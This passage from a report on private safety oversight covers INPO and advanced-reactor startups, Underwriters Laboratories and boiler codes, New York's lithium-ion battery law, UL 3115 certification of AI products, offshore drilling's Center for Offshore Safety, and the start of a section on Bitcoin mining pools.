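Of the other eight, Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme as early as 2026, and Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join an INPO programme. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply. Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early for us to fully commit", because INPO's model might not suit small reactors and the NRC had not yet settled how it would oversee them. Aalo would meanwhile follow INPO's best practices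 on its own.

Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, suggested a simpler reason, which is that startups question any expense that doesn't directly help them make money. Unlike the utilities, they have not seen INPO's advice make a plant more reliable, so they are more likely to regard it as red tape. Many also have no running plants, so they have less to lose from someone else's accident than a utility does.

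Jeff Place, an INPO executive, replied that an accident at any company would endanger the whole industry. He also argued that membership can save money, since recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10m. He acknowledged that INPO had developed around large conventional reactors, and said it was inviting newcomers onto a committee to help shape its support for them. Eleven reactor vendors were already in the supplier programme, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. Insurers may also put pressure on the newcomers, as they do on the utilities.

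Meanwhile, the NRC was reducing its oversight at the White House's direction. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, defended a plan for fewer plant inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This argument is reasonable for plants that INPO evaluates, but it doesn't apply to a startup that stays out, and Aalo was waiting to see the NRC's rules before deciding whether to join. The data can't show how far INPO could replace federal inspections, because they come from decades when reactors had both kinds of oversight.

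Federal rules continued to change. In July the NRC issued a 553-page proposal to rewrite reactor licensing (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). In September its chairman defended removing the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", arguing that clear dose thresholds would replace a vague expectation without lowering the standard of safety (POWER Magazine, *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, 2026).

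TerraPower announced on 21 July 2026 that it had joined INPO as an operating member, the first advanced reactor company to do so. It is not in the pilot programme. It joined well before it will have a plant to run. It is building a 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming and plans to apply for an operating licence by March 2028, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

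Three of the faster-moving pilot companies, Antares, Valar and Aalo, had each achieved a self-sustaining nuclear reaction by late July, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC*. None of the three had committed to INPO when Camacho asked in April. By early November, five new designs had reached that stage since June, according to POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

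## Historical record: Underwriters Laboratories, insurers and the boiler code

The nuclear utilities' insurer, which sees INPO's grades, follows an old practice among American insurers of inspecting what they cover. Fire insurers paid for the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), and a boiler insurer was sending out inspectors almost 50 years before engineers published a national boiler code. Governments later gave legal force to much of this private work.

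### A laboratory for fire insurers

In 1892, insurers considered refusing to cover the World's Columbian Exposition, a fair due to open in Chicago the next year. Its builders had run miles of electric wiring through halls made of jute and plaster. The insurers brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected wiring for Boston's fire insurers, and agreed to cover the fair at least partly because of his inspections. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorized history of Underwriters Laboratories, Merrill had already proposed a testing laboratory to the Boston insurers, who rejected it.

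Chicago's insurers were more receptive. Two regional insurers' associations gave Merrill enough support for two employees and $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The laboratory opened above a fire station. Its first report, dated 24 March 1894, found that a type of asbestos paper was fireproof, as its maker claimed, but not an insulator. In 1895 Merrill's team ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

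Insurers had a reason to pay for tests that manufacturers lacked. Suppose that a safer light switch costs 5 cents more to make, and that the ordinary switch burns down one $10,000 building for every 50,000 sold. The expected damage is:

*$10,000 ÷ 50,000 = 20 cents per switch*

The safer switch is worth the extra money, but its maker would be spending 5 cents to save someone else 20 cents. At the time, American courts generally didn't let victims of a faulty product sue a manufacturer who hadn't sold it to them directly. But the fire insurer had to pay for the building, and it could tell customers to install the safer switch and charge more or refuse cover if they didn't.

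This incentive has limits. An insurer can raise its premiums to cover the fires it expects, so it doesn't need to prevent them all. Fire insurers also paid mainly for damaged property, which gave them less reason to worry about products that harmed people without starting a fire.

### From sample to label

For example, Arvin, which made table radios for the retailer Sears, submitted each new model to UL for testing, even if it closely resembled the last one. In an impact test, the bottom of one model cracked so badly that a person could have reached in and touched a live part. John Drengenberg, a UL engineer who started handling product tests in 1966, told Arvin, which reinforced the casing. Several months later, he checked a radio in a Sears store and found the reinforcement.

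When a product passes, UL lists it in directories for insurers and building inspectors, and the maker may attach UL's label, which was introduced in 1906. In the early years, councils of experts, many of them insurers, reviewed the engineers' findings before UL approved a product. In 1916, a test took a month on average, and about half of the products passed. A maker whose product failed could change it and pay for another test.

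A good sample doesn't guarantee that the factory will keep making the product the same way, so UL sends inspectors to factories with a handbook for each product to compare the goods with the approved design. In the early 20th century, inspectors tested every section of fire hose. In 1977, UL made 254,000 unannounced factory inspections and issued 2 billion labels, or about one inspection for every 8,000 labels.

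If an inspector finds that the goods no longer match the design, the maker has to correct them or remove the label. UL can also cancel the listing, but it can't fine the maker or order a recall, so its power over the maker depends on how many customers insist on the label.

### How the mark became hard to refuse

Insurers were the first to insist on UL approval. UL sent them bulletins about the products that passed its tests, which they could use when deciding what to cover. Manufacturers responded quickly. Merrill recalled that when an early report criticized some standard fire sprinklers, their makers visited the laboratory and began making the suggested improvements. UL was issuing 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923.

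Large retailers added to the pressure. UL tested thousands of products that Sears sold through its catalogue and stores, and Sears executives sat on UL's consumer advisory board for years. A radio maker that lost its UL label could therefore lose one of the country's biggest customers.

Many city governments brought the insurers' preference closer to law by adopting the National Electrical Code, a model set of wiring rules first published in 1897. The code left local inspectors to approve equipment, but few could test a switch themselves, so they generally looked for a laboratory's listing. In 1910 and 1911, Merrill was president of the association that publishes the code. In 1914, UL, the association and the insurers' national board agreed that UL alone would judge whether a device was suitable.

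The label was still voluntary for many goods. In 1971 the Chicago Tribune reported that a manufacturer could sell a kitchen range without any electrical safety test.

Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in 1970, and the agency required employers to use tested equipment for many purposes. Its rules at first named only UL and one other laboratory, which a group of insurers ran. After a smaller competitor sued, the agency set up a programme in 1988 to recognize any laboratory that met its conditions, so employers who needed a laboratory's mark were no longer limited to those two.

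By then UL had become, in Potoski and Prakash's terms, a club with a very valuable label, because a manufacturer that gave up the label risked losing retailers, contractors and industrial customers at once.

### Steam boilers

In April 1865, boilers exploded on the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat, killing more than 1,000 people. The next year, a group in Hartford, Connecticut, founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold inspections and insurance together. Like the fire insurers, it lost money when equipment failed, but it sent its own inspectors to examine each boiler in use.

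Inspection could not catch every defect. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a crack in a lap seam, a joint where one steel plate overlaps another. The overlap keeps the shell from being perfectly round, so pressure bends the metal slightly at the joint. Over the years the bending can start a crack that the outer plate hides from inspectors. The best remedy was to stop making large boilers with this kind of joint.

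Massachusetts set legal rules for building boilers in 1907, and Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers might have to build a different boiler for every state, so they had a reason to want one good code. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers appointed a committee in 1911 and published its code in an edition dated 1914, which it formally adopted in early 1915.

The code included a formula for the highest pressure at which an owner could run a boiler:

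*maximum pressure = (strength of the steel × plate thickness × joint efficiency) ÷ (radius of the shell × 5)*

Joint efficiency is the strength of the seam as a share of the strength of solid plate. For example, a boiler with a radius of 30 inches might be made from half-inch plate that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, with a joint efficiency of 80%. It should burst at about 733 pounds per square inch, so the code allowed a fifth of that, or 147. The factor of five left a margin for corrosion, poor workmanship and errors in the calculation. The code also restricted lap seams to small boilers running at low pressure.

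The boiler code set rules about results, which an inspector could check with a ruler and a pressure gauge, unlike Responsible Care's management practices. The engineers' society that wrote the code could not impose it, but states and cities adopted it in laws that punished owners who ignored it. Inspectors working for insurers and governments checked the boilers. In 1919 state inspectors formed a National Board to standardize their work, so that a boiler approved in one state would be acceptable in another.

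### Misleading labels

Federal Pacific Electric sold circuit breakers for millions of American homes from the 1950s to the 1980s. A breaker should cut off the current before an overloaded wire gets hot enough to start a fire. Federal Pacific's breakers carried the UL label, but in 1980 the company's new owner, Reliance Electric, disclosed that many of the UL listings had been obtained through deceptive and improper practices by Federal Pacific. UL then withdrew many of them.

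UL's own checks had not exposed the cheating in all those years. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission later confirmed that some of the breakers failed UL's tests. The commission closed its investigation in 1983 without deciding whether the breakers were dangerous in homes, because finding out would have cost several million dollars. In 2002 a New Jersey court ruled that Federal Pacific had committed consumer fraud by selling breakers that had not been tested as their labels implied.

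In 2012 the engineers Jesse Aronstein and Richard Lowry estimated that these breakers were involved in about 2,800 fires and 13 deaths a year. The estimate is rough because it depends on assumptions about how often a working breaker would have prevented the fire. Withdrawing a label does nothing about products already in people's walls, and a homeowner may go on trusting the label for decades.

Tests can also mislead when everyone is honest. In the 1960s and early 1970s, manufacturers sold plastic foam for buildings and furniture using terms such as "self-extinguishing" and "slow-burning". They relied mainly on tests in which a technician held a small flame to a strip of foam. In a real room, where walls and ceilings trap heat, the same foam could burn fiercely and give off thick smoke.

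The Federal Trade Commission brought a complaint in 1973 against the plastics industry's trade association, more than two dozen manufacturers and the American Society for Testing and Materials, which had published the small test. They settled in 1974, and the companies agreed to drop the misleading terms, warn past customers and pay for a $5m research programme. The commission did not accuse UL, but it also doubted the foam results from a larger test developed by a UL engineer, in which flames spread along a long tunnel. A product can fully meet a standard and still be dangerous if the test doesn't resemble the conditions in which people get hurt.

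Asbestos was a more serious mistake. UL's history acknowledges that UL and other fire prevention experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Asbestos resisted fire, which the fire insurers were paying to prevent, but inhaling its fibres caused fatal diseases. The history argues that asbestos also saved many lives, but doesn't weigh them against the deaths.

### Did the standards reduce accidents?

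The history credits UL with preventing "untold thousands of injuries and deaths", but nobody has a good way to check that number. The evidence that manufacturers changed their conduct is much better. Sprinkler makers altered their designs after UL criticized them, Arvin strengthened its radio, and about half the products submitted in 1916 failed at first. Some manufacturers would have fixed these faults anyway, but probably not all.

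National fire losses don't show an obvious benefit from UL's testing. Alvah Small, a UL vice president, complained in 1922 that fires had destroyed nearly $500m of property the year before and that the annual loss was still growing. By then UL had been testing products for 27 years. But the country had far more buildings and electrical equipment than in 1894, so losses might have been higher without UL. Better building codes and fire brigades complicate any comparison with later years.

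For single products, the timing can be more informative. UL Standards & Engagement, the nonprofit that now writes UL's standards, says that deaths and injuries from automatic garage doors fell significantly after its 1991 requirement for a second safeguard against trapping people. This is the organization's own assessment, and Congress had ordered the same kind of protection in 1990. The safeguard probably worked, but a voluntary standard alone might not have spread it so widely.

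Boilers have the most impressive record. Around 1900, roughly 300 to 500 boilers exploded each year in the United States, killing 200 to 400 people, according to the usual counts, which rely heavily on newspaper reports. From 1992 to 2001, the National Board recorded about 130 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels, or 13 a year, although the population had almost quadrupled. The two counts cover different equipment and come from different sources, but those differences could hardly explain a fall in deaths of more than 90%.

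Boiler explosions declined partly for reasons other than the code. Steelmakers learned to produce sounder plate, welding replaced rivets, and many factories scrapped their boilers when they began buying electricity. Still, engineers could explain why lap seams cracked, and the code ended their use in large new boilers. The code therefore probably prevented some explosions, but it is not possible to say how many. States adopted it in different years, so a researcher with reliable yearly counts of boilers and explosions in each state could make a better estimate.

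### Who pays the tester

UL stopped depending on the insurers' money in 1917 and from then on relied on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested. The insurers' national board was worried about being drawn into lawsuits over UL's verdicts, and Merrill disliked the impression that the insurers controlled the laboratory.

Charging manufacturers for testing creates a conflict of interest, because a laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers. UL charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, so it gained nothing immediately by passing a bad one. But manufacturers submit new products every year and can take them to a competitor, so a laboratory may still be less strict with a large customer.

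For a long time, UL was partly protected from this pressure because manufacturers had few alternatives. Its history describes a "quasi-monopoly position" that weakened in the late 20th century. In 1977 UL's president called for better service to manufacturers, and by the late 1980s UL had its first sales force. Quicker service doesn't have to mean weaker tests. But when the government allowed more laboratories to compete in 1988, manufacturers got the chance to look for a more lenient tester, along with lower prices and shorter waits.

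In 2022 UL reorganized into three organizations. UL Research Institutes and UL Standards & Engagement are nonprofits, while UL Solutions is a company that tests and certifies products. This separates the people who write a standard from the business that charges companies for testing and certification. Brady's *129 Years* describes the three organizations as operating independently with a common mission.

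The separation is incomplete. Brady was both chief executive of the research nonprofit and chair of the standards nonprofit's board. The standards nonprofit sold shares in UL Solutions to the public in 2024 and remained its main owner. It therefore stood to gain when a new standard brought UL Solutions certification work, even though it did none of that work itself. It would also benefit if more laws required certification.

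### New York City's battery law

One such law covers the lithium-ion batteries in electric bikes and scooters. A damaged or overcharged battery can heat itself until it explodes, and New York's delivery workers often charge theirs in small flats. The City (2023) reported that battery fires in New York rose from 30 in 2019 to 220 in 2022.

The city council voted unanimously for the law, and the mayor signed it on 20 March 2023. It prohibits anyone from selling, leasing or renting out these vehicles in the city unless an accredited laboratory has certified the battery and electrical system to the relevant UL standards. The law took effect that September. In 2024 the council raised the penalties and let the fire department enforce them.

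The FDNY's figures for 2023 come from its *Local Law 40 of 2023* (2024), and those for 2024 come from the next edition (2025). The 2025 totals come from Wuthmann's *FDNY data shows lithium-ion battery fires on track to surpass last year's* (2026), and the 2026 totals come from BKReader's *NYC Council Seeks Answers as Lithium-Ion Battery Fires Increase*.

| Year | Battery fires | Fires in buildings | Injuries | Deaths |
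|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 220 | not given | not given | 6 |
| 2023 | 268 | 178 | 150 | 18 |
| 2024 | 279 | 144 | 99 | 6 |
| 2025 | 292 | not given | 51 | 1 |
| 2026, to early November | 406 | not given | 70 | 9 |

UL Standards & Engagement linked its standards to the fall from 18 deaths to one, and also mentioned public education and a scheme that let delivery workers trade in uncertified bikes. The law may have helped, but 13 of the 18 deaths in 2023 had occurred by 20 June, almost three months before it took effect, and four of those were in a single fire above a bike shop. Deaths would probably have fallen after such a bad year even without the law, another example of regression to the mean.

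The total number of fires never fell. Between 2023 and 2024, fires in buildings dropped by 19% and deaths dropped by 67%. Most of the drop in deaths came from a lower death rate, which went from about 10 to about 4 per 100 building fires. People may have been charging batteries in safer places or escaping sooner, or they may have been luckier. Certification could also have made some fires less severe, but the figures can't show this because they don't separate certified batteries from others.

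Then the trend reversed. By mid-July 2026 the city had recorded 235 fires, up from 138 a year earlier, according to *FDNY reports NYC's first Li-ion battery fire death of 2026* (Mixson, 2026). Fires outside buildings almost tripled, from 48 to 137, while those inside rose only from 90 to 98. *'Everyone Should Be Furious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) reported that many old batteries were wearing out and that 87 had caught fire in garbage trucks during the year. A law about sales can't make existing batteries safe or ensure that people dispose of them properly.

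The autumn was much deadlier. Lebowitz counted five deaths by mid-October, and a fire in Brooklyn on 5 November killed six more people. Komanoff (2026), in *GET OUT*, wrote that this fire and another in the Bronx had together killed ten, and that substandard batteries had probably caused both. If so, about 15 people died that year, and the apparent success of 2025 had almost disappeared. The table's lower figure of nine comes from a council announcement the day after the Brooklyn fire, according to EconoTimes' *New York City Battery Fires Reach 406 as Council Sets Safety Hearing* (2026).

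Uncertified batteries remain easy to buy. Inspectors found some in a two-month sweep of more than 200 shops, according to FireRescue1's *NYC e-bike shop sweep finds 136 violations amid deadly battery fires* (2026). At a council hearing recorded by citymeetings.nyc (2025), a fire official said the law was less effective because people could shop across the river, and asked for federal controls on imports. Labels can also be fake. After a fire in Queens killed a 19-year-old and a 7-year-old in April 2023, investigators recovered a charger with a counterfeit UL mark, according to a presentation by the firefighters' union IAFF (2026).

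The law's effect is therefore unproven, but the 2026 figures don't show that it failed. A useful study would compare fires from certified and uncertified batteries of the same age and adjust for how heavily their owners used them, because a delivery worker may charge a battery several times a day and wear it out much sooner than a commuter would.

### UL 3115 and products containing AI

On 31 October 2025 UL Solutions published UL 3115, safety criteria for products that contain AI. Three days later, UL Solutions (2025) announced a certification service and said that testing and assessment would cover matters such as reliability, transparency, privacy, security and bias. The first customers include Qcells, for software that manages energy use in data centres, and Omniconn, for a platform that runs building systems, including fire safety signals.

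So far, UL Solutions has delivered the certification "entirely through document review", its chief scientist, Robert Slone, said in *Building Trust in AI* (2026). Customers send in documents describing how they built their systems. Reviewers can find a missing safeguard or an inconsistent claim, but a system may behave differently from its documents. UL's engineers found the weakness in Arvin's radio by hitting it, and might have missed it if they had only read the design.

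Slone also said that the company does not declare AI "safe" in general, and that a certificate applies to one version of a product, for one use, at one time. The company's descriptions of UL 3115 don't mention tests of whether a powerful general-purpose model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon. Certifying a piece of software also does not certify the machine that contains it.

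The contract, UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026), keeps several features of the old label. A certificate lasts three years, with a check every year, and inspectors may visit without notice. UL Solutions can withdraw the certificate if the customer fails a check, misuses the mark or changes the product without telling the company. The customer must then stop using both the certificate and the mark. UL Solutions' liability for its mistakes is limited to what the customer paid for the service, so it bears very little of the cost of an accident. By contrast, the fire insurers who financed Merrill had to pay when a building burned down.

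UL 3115 also bypasses the separation between UL's standards writers and its testers. It is an "outline of investigation", a provisional document that UL Solutions writes itself when no UL standard exists. This allows quick updates, which is useful for AI. But UL Solutions also charges for judging whether products meet the criteria, and it sells advice and training on AI safety.

It is difficult to certify software for three years when it changes often. A boiler inspector can return to the same steel shell each year, but a developer may update an AI product every week. Between annual checks, UL Solutions relies largely on customers to tell it about changes. The contract requires them to report every change to the product, and UL Solutions decides whether the change requires another assessment.

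## Accident inquiries: offshore oil's attempt to copy INPO

In offshore drilling, as in wiring and boilers, the government gave legal force to rules that a private body had written. On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people and seriously injuring 17. About 5 million barrels of oil spilled. A presidential commission recommended that oil companies set up their own version of INPO, but the body they created, the Center for Offshore Safety, has few of INPO's strengths.

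### From the cement to the boardroom

BP had hired Transocean to drill the well and Halliburton to cement it. On the day of the accident, the crew was temporarily closing the well. The commission's chief counsel and a panel of engineers reconstructed what went wrong, and the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) summarizes their findings.

Cement at the bottom of the well should have kept oil and gas out, but it failed. Some of Halliburton's tests had shown that the mixture was unstable. BP finished its plan for closing the well only at the last minute, and the plan had the crew replace heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater before adding another barrier. A pressure test showed that oil and gas were leaking in, but BP's supervisors accepted a mistaken explanation from members of Transocean's crew. For about 50 minutes, nobody noticed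 that the well was flowing. By the time the crew activated the blowout preventer, a large set of valves on the sea floor, gas had risen past it.

The chief counsel concluded that every technical failure could be traced to management errors. Transocean, for example, had not told the crew what it had learned from a similar near miss. In *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, looked for causes at higher levels of the companies. It found that Transocean's bonuses gave too little weight to preventing major accidents. It also found a 2008 BP presentation that proposed dividing responsibility for each safety barrier between BP and its drilling contractors, which BP never did.

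Inquiries do this best, but what they find depends on how far back the investigators look. BP's own investigation was much narrower. Richard Sears, the commission's chief scientific adviser, said that BP seemed to treat the accident as starting at 9:49 that evening, although in some ways it had begun in early 2009, when BP designed the well.

Inquiries are much worse at showing which faults make an accident likely, because they study only failures. In March 2010, consultants surveyed the rig's crew for Transocean and found safety management "relatively strong" in many respects. But 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. To know whether that figure was a warning, as it seems after the explosion, investigators would need the same figure from many rigs that never had a blowout.

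### A standard-setter that lobbied

No federal rule covered the pressure test that the supervisors misread, and there were no meaningful requirements for testing cement. The oil spill commission's *Lessons Learned* (2011) attributed such gaps partly to the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association. API wrote many of the industry's safety standards, and the Interior Department, which regulated offshore drilling, had long adopted them as federal regulations. API was also the industry's principal lobbyist, and it regularly opposed rules that would raise its members' costs.

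An industry representative told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning a level that almost every operator could easily meet. API works by consensus, so it has to satisfy companies that would find a stricter standard expensive. Because the government relied on these standards, a weak standard could become a weak regulation.

The evidence that API's standards had deteriorated comes largely from what industry officials told the commission, but its lobbying is easier to establish. In 1993 API published a voluntary guide, Recommended Practice 75, on how offshore companies should manage safety. When the regulator later tried to make safety management systems compulsory, API resisted for years. It also opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped identify risks. Britain had adopted a stricter approach after the Piper Alpha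 platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Companies there must show the regulator how they will control an installation's hazards before work begins. The United States made API's guide compulsory only in October 2010, six months after the Macondo blowout.

### One accident or an industry's failure?

API objected that the commission had cast doubt on a whole industry because of one accident. BP's history partly supported this objection. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and a year later its poorly maintained pipelines in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil. A panel BP appointed after Texas City found that managers had not distinguished between preventing everyday injuries and preventing major accidents. ExxonMobil, by contrast, had overhauled its safety system after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in 1989 and reported very low injury rates.

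However, the problems at Macondo also involved BP's contractors, whose weaknesses could affect its competitors too. Transocean was the world's largest operator of offshore rigs, and Halliburton had worked on most of the world's producing deepwater wells. Halliburton had cemented another well that blew out off Australia in 2009, although the Australian inquiry held the operator responsible.

The commission also had evidence from outside the accident. Between 1996 and 2009, companies in the Gulf reported 79 losses of well control, in which oil or gas flowed uncontrolled. The commission's list of these incidents names BP in only five. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times higher in US waters than in European waters, even though many of the same companies worked in both.

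Together, the list and the death rates make it hard to blame a single bad company, though neither measures the risk of a disaster like Macondo. The list doesn't give the number of wells drilled, and the death rates include falls and other everyday accidents. API was right that one blowout can't prove an industry-wide failure, but the commission also relied on other evidence.

### The case for an INPO for oil

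The commission thought oil companies had the same reason to police each other that nuclear utilities had after Three Mile Island. The government suspended deepwater drilling after the spill, even for companies that had nothing to do with Macondo. According to early reports, insurance premiums rose by as much as 25% in shallow water and 50% for deepwater rigs. Oil companies could also afford a body like INPO.

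The government had particularly strong leverage to make companies join, because it manages the oil under federal waters for the public and could make membership a condition of the leases companies need to extract it. The commission recommended that new leases require operators either to join a safety institute or to agree to audits.

The commission wanted this institute to be independent of API, which it considered unsuitable for policing the industry. The institute's own staff would audit companies with help from experts on loan, as at INPO, and companies would report their scores to their directors and insurers. The institute would begin with the riskiest wells and require members to hold their contractors to the same rules.

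The proposed industry body would supplement federal regulation, not replace it. The commission cited coal ash as an example of what had happened when regulators relied on voluntary programmes. Electric utilities had avoided federal rules on the ash by offering a voluntary plan to manage it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

The commission also recognized several obstacles to copying INPO. Only 26 utilities ran reactors at the time, and their reactors stayed at fixed sites and used few designs. The Gulf had about 75 well operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016). Rigs move between wells with different geology, so inspectors can't get to know a site the way they can a reactor.

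Oil companies also had more secrets to protect. Michael Bromwich, the head of the federal offshore regulator, warned that companies might not want competitors' staff to see their technology. Executives also worried that cooperating on safety could lead to antitrust claims.

The industry was divided even over how to contain the next spill. Four of the largest companies committed $1bn to a shared system for capping wells, while many smaller producers preferred a cheaper one. Congress considered raising the $75m limit on what a company owed for damages from an offshore spill. The limit did not apply to clean-up costs or in cases such as gross negligence. Efforts to raise it stalled partly because small producers feared they could not afford the insurance.

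The commission treated shared exposure to accidents as a similarity between the two industries, but this exposure was probably weaker in oil. A large oil company can drill elsewhere while the Gulf is closed, and motorists still need fuel, whereas a utility can't move its reactor to another country if the public turns against nuclear power.

The nuclear utilities had also been isolated from each other before 1979, so fragmentation alone didn't rule out an INPO for oil. But there were fewer utilities than oil companies to persuade, and the utilities had more to lose if INPO failed.

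### What the industry built

In 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety within API. At first only deepwater operators could be full members, but in early 2015 the center opened membership to every company working offshore. It publishes guidance, collects safety data from members and holds meetings where members share lessons.

| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every US reactor operator | Companies producing about 60% of US offshore oil and gas, as of 2023 |
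| Link to the industry's lobbyist | Separate organization | Part of API |
| Who inspects | INPO staff and employees of other utilities | Auditors whom the operator hires and pays, from firms the center accredits |
| Pressure from other companies | Chief executives learn each other's grades | No comparable meeting of chief executives |
| Cost of leaving | Possible loss of insurance | The company keeps its leases and its access to the center's guidance |

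The center is part of API's technical side, which is separate from its lobbyists. The National Academies saw a practical advantage in housing it within API, because the center didn't have to pay for its own administration and could spend more on safety. But API still has an interest in avoiding expensive rules, and the center is poorly placed to argue for them.

The National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) suggested making the center independent of API and requiring every offshore company to join. Charlie Williams, then the center's director, replied that it was already running many of the programmes the Academies wanted and that companies could use its tools without joining (Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, 2016). Free guidance probably helps safety, since a small producer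 can use it straight away, but it also means a company loses little by resigning or being expelled.

The center later cut its membership fee to a nominal amount, which attracted smaller companies, but many important companies still stayed out. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog that follows offshore safety, noted that only two drilling contractors were members when the center published its data for 2024. Transocean, which had owned the Deepwater Horizon, was not a member, and neither was Cox, the operator with by far the most violations that year.

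### Audits and missing deaths

The center has the most influence over audits. Federal rules now require each operator to have an outside firm audit its safety management system, and the center accredits those firms. In 2012, a National Academies committee had preferred auditors who worked for the company but were independent of the facility being audited, because managers might be more willing to act on their advice. The regulator chose outside auditors, presumably because the public would trust them more.

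By 2020, after three rounds of audits, operators were making better use of their safety systems, but their commitment was uneven. Those in shallow water had twice as many deficiencies as those in deep water. Operators must send the regulator a plan to correct each deficiency, but the plan doesn't have to address the underlying cause.

The center's published data are less useful for judging the industry. Its first report covered 2013 and recorded no deaths or losses of well control in the deepwater Gulf. Oil & Gas Journal's *COS report finds US offshore operations safer, can improve* (2015) described the industry as safer than ever, based on that one year of data.

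The blog Bud's Offshore Energy compared the center's later reports with federal records and found that the center had counted only three of 12 occupational deaths between 2020 and 2024. All five deaths in 2022 occurred at facilities run by non-members, so the center may have reported accurately on its own members that year. But the center reported no deaths for 2024, and the blog found one that occurred during work for a member. The center doesn't name the companies responsible for serious incidents, so outsiders can't use its reports to identify the worst performers.

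A separate system, SafeOCS, has attracted more companies. The federal safety bureau pays for it, and a neutral organization collects the reports and removes names before publishing totals. By July 2022, companies responsible for 92% of offshore production were voluntarily sharing incident data through it. But few workers report directly to SafeOCS, while a similar aviation system receives about 100,000 reports a year. Offshore workers lack the legal protection that aviation workers have when they report their own mistakes. Oil companies also worry that their reports could be used against them in court.

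### Did offshore drilling become safer?

In 2016 the Chemical Safety Board concluded that the new federal rules did not give the regulator an adequate way to prevent major accidents, and that "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance" persisted in the Gulf. The rules required companies to have a safety management system but not to reduce risk as far as was reasonably practicable. The board also wanted independent experts to verify critical safety equipment before drilling began. It was criticizing the federal rules rather than the center, but those rules were based on API's guide, and the center's main work was helping companies follow them.

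The National Academies were more positive in 2023. They rated the industry from 1 to 5 on how well it managed 15 elements of catastrophic risk, and judged that most of the industry was approaching the middle of the scale after considerable improvement since 2010. Companies had updated more than 250 safety standards, improved training and spent billions of dollars on equipment to cap blown-out wells. But the Academies found little visible evidence of a joint effort to improve safety culture, and the center was not bringing top executives together to put pressure on weak companies.

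These ratings are expert judgements, because the committee found too little data to measure how the risk had changed. Williams, who had retired as the center's director in 2020 and still consulted for it, was a member of the committee. The National Academies disclosed this conflict of interest and said they needed someone with experience of industry-led changes in drilling. The conflict matters more because the ratings depend on judgement, though it doesn't show that they were biased. Even if the ratings are right, they can't separate the center's contribution from that of stricter federal rules and better equipment.

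Contractors remain a weak point. They do at least 80% of the work offshore, but the US regulator can apply its safety management rules only to operators, who must supervise their contractors. North Sea regulators can apply their rules to contractors directly. The commission wanted its institute to extend safety rules to contractors through its members, but a voluntary body can't do this for contractors working for operators that don't join.

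Preparing for the last accident can also leave other dangers unaddressed. The commission warned that the first new containment systems could handle a spill like Macondo but not one like the 1979 Ixtoc disaster, when the rig collapsed on top of the well. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the industry had prepared better for tanker accidents but had not done enough about deepwater drilling.

In July 2026 the Interior Department reversed one of the main reforms that followed the accident by merging the bureau responsible for offshore safety with the one that leases drilling rights (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The department said the merger would improve safety and efficiency, while critics said it undid a key protection. The National Academies had found no compelling evidence that the original combined agency had overseen the industry improperly, so the merger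 may matter less than the loss of staff. The two bureaus once had 1,500 full-time employees but had about 1,000 in 2026, and the administration proposed cutting that to 874 (E&E News, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). These totals include leasing staff, so they don't show how many safety inspectors remain.

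## Public ledger data: Bitcoin mining pools and the 51% problem

Outsiders could check the Center for Offshore Safety's figures only by comparing them with federal accident records. Bitcoin's public ledger makes mining pools much easier to check. In 2014 a pool called GHash.IO reached about half of the network's computing power and then promised to stay below 40%. It stayed below 40%, but the ledger suggests that the promise had little effect.

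### Blocks, pools and reversed payments

Bitcoin has no bank to keep its accounts. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the paper that introduced the currency, proposed that competing computers, now called miners, keep them instead. Miners gather recent payments into a block and race to find a number that solves a mathematical puzzle. They can only guess, so a miner's chance of winning depends on how many guesses its machines make per second. The winner adds the block to the chain of earlier ones and collects new bitcoins. In June 2014, a block appeared about every ten minutes and earned its miner 25 bitcoins, then worth about $15,000, according to Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* (2014).

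A miner with a few machines might wait years to win a block, so most miners join a pool and share the rewards. The members own the machines, but the pool's operator usually decides which payments go into the blocks.

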